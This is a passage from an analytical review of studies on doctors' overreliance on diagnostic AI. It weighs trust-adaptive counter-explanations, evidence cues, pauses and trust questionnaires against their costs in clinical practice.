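The experiment also weakens the case for singling out trusting doctors. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability significantly affected whom they treated. The effect of positive attitudes was fairly close to significance (p = 0.073), so a modest influence remains possible. Still, the labels affected physicians in general, which suggests that sceptics need help too. The setting was extreme, however. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label and were not told whether the AI had passed any tests, so they had some reason to assume that it worked.

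### Help that adapts to current trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026) came closest to testing what Küper and colleagues recommend. The researchers varied the help participants received according to how much the participants trusted the AI at that moment. Some participants were doctors, recruited online, who diagnosed 30 patients from written lists of symptoms. For each patient, the doctors chose one of four diagnoses, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and chose again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated and was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the doctors without it.

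In a preliminary study, 20 doctors saw an AI's diagnoses with a confidence score that matched its accuracy, but had no extra help. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. The confidence score alone therefore did not prevent overreliance.

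The difference between 26 and 8 per cent is large but imprecise, because the AI gave these doctors only about 170 wrong diagnoses in total. It may also combine two patterns, since some doctors may trust the AI throughout and accept more of its mistakes, while the same doctor may accept more mistakes after a run of good advice. Only the first pattern would resemble the effect of a disposition to trust.

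The main experiments offered two kinds of help, both written by a language model:

- When trust was 4 or lower, people saw a supporting explanation, a few sentences arguing for the AI's answer.
- When trust was 9 or 10, they saw a counter-explanation, which kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons to doubt it.

In one example, the AI correctly diagnosed acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old boy with a sore throat and a hoarse voice. The counter-explanation was that pain in his right tonsil could suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis. A doctor could check this against the symptoms on the screen, which takes less work than redoing the diagnosis.

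Srinivasan and Thomason tested explanations chosen to suit users' current trust in three settings: doctors making diagnoses, lay people answering science questions with the same kind of AI, and lay people doing so with an overconfident AI. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 per cent and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 per cent. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced rejection of right advice by 13 to 31 per cent and raised accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent. Switching between the two kinds as trust changed worked better than using either alone, both for doctors and for lay people whose AI was not overconfident.

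Counter-explanations may have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason added the rate of accepting wrong advice to the rate of rejecting right advice, and this total fell by 19 to 36 per cent. In the setting where acceptance of wrong advice fell by only 10 per cent, rejection of right advice must also have fallen for the total to drop by at least 19 per cent. Greater suspicion would have made people reject more right advice.

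Explanations were less useful when they appeared all the time. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones. Among lay people using the overconfident AI, those who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than those who never saw them. People may stop paying attention to a warning that appears on every case.

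Making users wait ten seconds, without giving them new information, also reduced overreliance when their trust was high, though Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses only on lay people with the honest AI. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" made little difference.

The largest gains come from comparing moments of high or low trust, but the help could itself change people's trust, a problem that random assignment does not remove. A doctor who read several counter-explanations might lower her trust rating to 7, and her later decisions would then drop out of the high-trust comparison. The doctors who remained might differ from those in the control group. Across all disagreements, whatever the level of trust, the effects of counter-explanations were smaller but mostly in the same direction. Each group also had only 20 doctors.

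The method also responds to current trust, not to a general propensity to trust technology. A doctor's current trust can fall after a few bad diagnoses while her general propensity stays the same. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier research in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI, and chose to track changing trust instead.

This method would be hard to use in a clinic. The doctors in the study learned the right answer after every case, which practising dermatologists do not. The software would also have to ask dermatologists about their trust repeatedly, because trust is hard to estimate from behaviour alone. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from earlier cases, and the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's actual ratings.

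### Whether trusting users look at the cue

Optional cues may not reach the trusting users who most need them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay people evaluated an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. For each verdict, participants could click to read two documents it was based on. Those who trusted the AI more reported using this evidence less often (r = −0.29) and the AI's explanations more often (r = 0.26).

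If these scores are normally distributed, about 41 per cent of people in the top half for trust would also be in the top half for use of evidence, compared with about 59 per cent of people in the bottom half for trust. Yazan and colleagues found a similar pattern among chatbot users. But Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted the AI less because they had read the evidence and found the AI's mistakes. They also asked about trust in this particular AI, not technology in general.

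The same experiment shows that design can largely overcome inattention. Warren and colleagues put the documents beside the AI's verdict, one click away. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people followed links to outside sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. A similar design for dermatologists might show comparable lesions with known biopsy results beside the photograph.

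One cue can also draw attention away from another. Eighty-three per cent of participants without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw one kind of explanation and 57 per cent of those who saw another. The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdicts, but in a clinic they might lead a busy doctor to skip the images. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer.

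Users may give little weight to a cue even when it is easy to see. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist with 13 years of experience was mainly interested in the heatmap, which marks suspicious areas of an X-ray, and only a little in the AI's confidence.

### Targeting trusting doctors or helping everyone

A hospital could give staff a questionnaire on propensity to trust technology and show extra cues only to high scorers. The questionnaire would be cheap, but it would be a poor guide to who needs them. Among the dermatologists, trust in the AI and relative self-reliance had a correlation of 0.21 in size, with more trusting people keeping fewer right answers. For normally distributed scores, the chance that someone above the median for trust is among the half who keep fewer right answers is

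1/2 + arcsin(0.21)/π ≈ 0.57

If a department of 100 dermatologists showed cues only to the more trusting half, about 28 of the 50 who most easily give up right answers would see them, and the other 22 would not.

A questionnaire on general disposition would probably do worse, because disposition is a step further from behaviour. If disposition correlates with trust in the AI at about 0.45 and affects reliance only through that trust, it would correlate with relative self-reliance at about 0.09. The chance would be 53 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. These figures may be too pessimistic, because each dermatologist's self-reliance score was based on very few cases. But even if the true correlation between trust and self-reliance were twice as high, the chance would be only 64 per cent.

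Showing the cue only to more trusting doctors would also fail to prevent much of the harm. Suppose half the doctors in a department score one point higher on propensity to trust than the other half. Based on the published estimates, the higher-scoring half would lose 17.4 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice, and the lower-scoring half 14.4 per cent. Roughly 45 per cent of the lost answers would therefore come from the lower-scoring half, who would never see the cue.

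The best argument for targeting is that constant cues become less effective, as they seem to have done in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. But a hospital could also limit cues by having the software ask for a second look only when it disagrees with the doctor. Among the dermatologists, disagreements made up 36 per cent of cases, and the AI was right in 71 per cent of those. A neutral request could prompt a trusting doctor to defend a right answer and a sceptical one to reconsider a wrong answer, without anyone having to identify which doctors are trusting. It is uncertain whether this would work. The face-matching experiment tested a design that showed people the AI's advice only when it contradicted them, and found no significant overall gain.

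Another alternative to a questionnaire would be to test behaviour directly. Srinivasan and Thomason describe work by Swaroop and colleagues that used trial questions to predict who would later overrely on AI. Such a test would need to be long. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists' results on two cases correlated at about 0.12. If the doctors being tested were as inconsistent, they would each need about 17 cases with wrong advice for the test to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, according to the standard formula relating reliability to test length. If the advice were wrong as often as it was for the dermatologists, each doctor would have to assess about 80 lesions to encounter that many cases with wrong advice.

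### What cues cost

A ten-second pause on each of 40 lesions takes less than seven minutes a day, but the irritation may matter more than the time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the steps that best reduced overreliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. Doctors who find a prompt annoying may learn to click through it, and a prompt they ignore takes time without preventing mistakes.

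A larger drawback is that a warier doctor also rejects right advice. The dermatologists corrected 139 errors and lost 82 right answers. A warning that halved both numbers would have saved 41 right answers but prevented about 70 corrections, leaving the group less accurate overall than without the warning.

Software companies may weigh these losses differently from patients. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about overreliance, because it could be liable when a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis. It has less to fear when a doctor ignores a right one, so it has a reason to prefer too many warnings to too few.

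Using a questionnaire to decide who gets extra prompts would create problems for staff. A manager might read a high score as poor judgment, although a trusting doctor may gain more from a good program than she loses. Staff who knew the questionnaire's purpose could easily disagree with the statement "Technology is reliable" to avoid the prompts. A doctor with a low score might conclude that she didn't need to check the program's advice.

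Adapting to users' trust without telling them would avoid some of these problems but would be hard to defend. Srinivasan and Thomason urge developers to disclose the adaptation. However, disclosure could weaken the effect. A doctor who knows that the program raises doubts whenever she reports high trust may treat those doubts as routine, or report lower trust, such as a 7, to make them stop.
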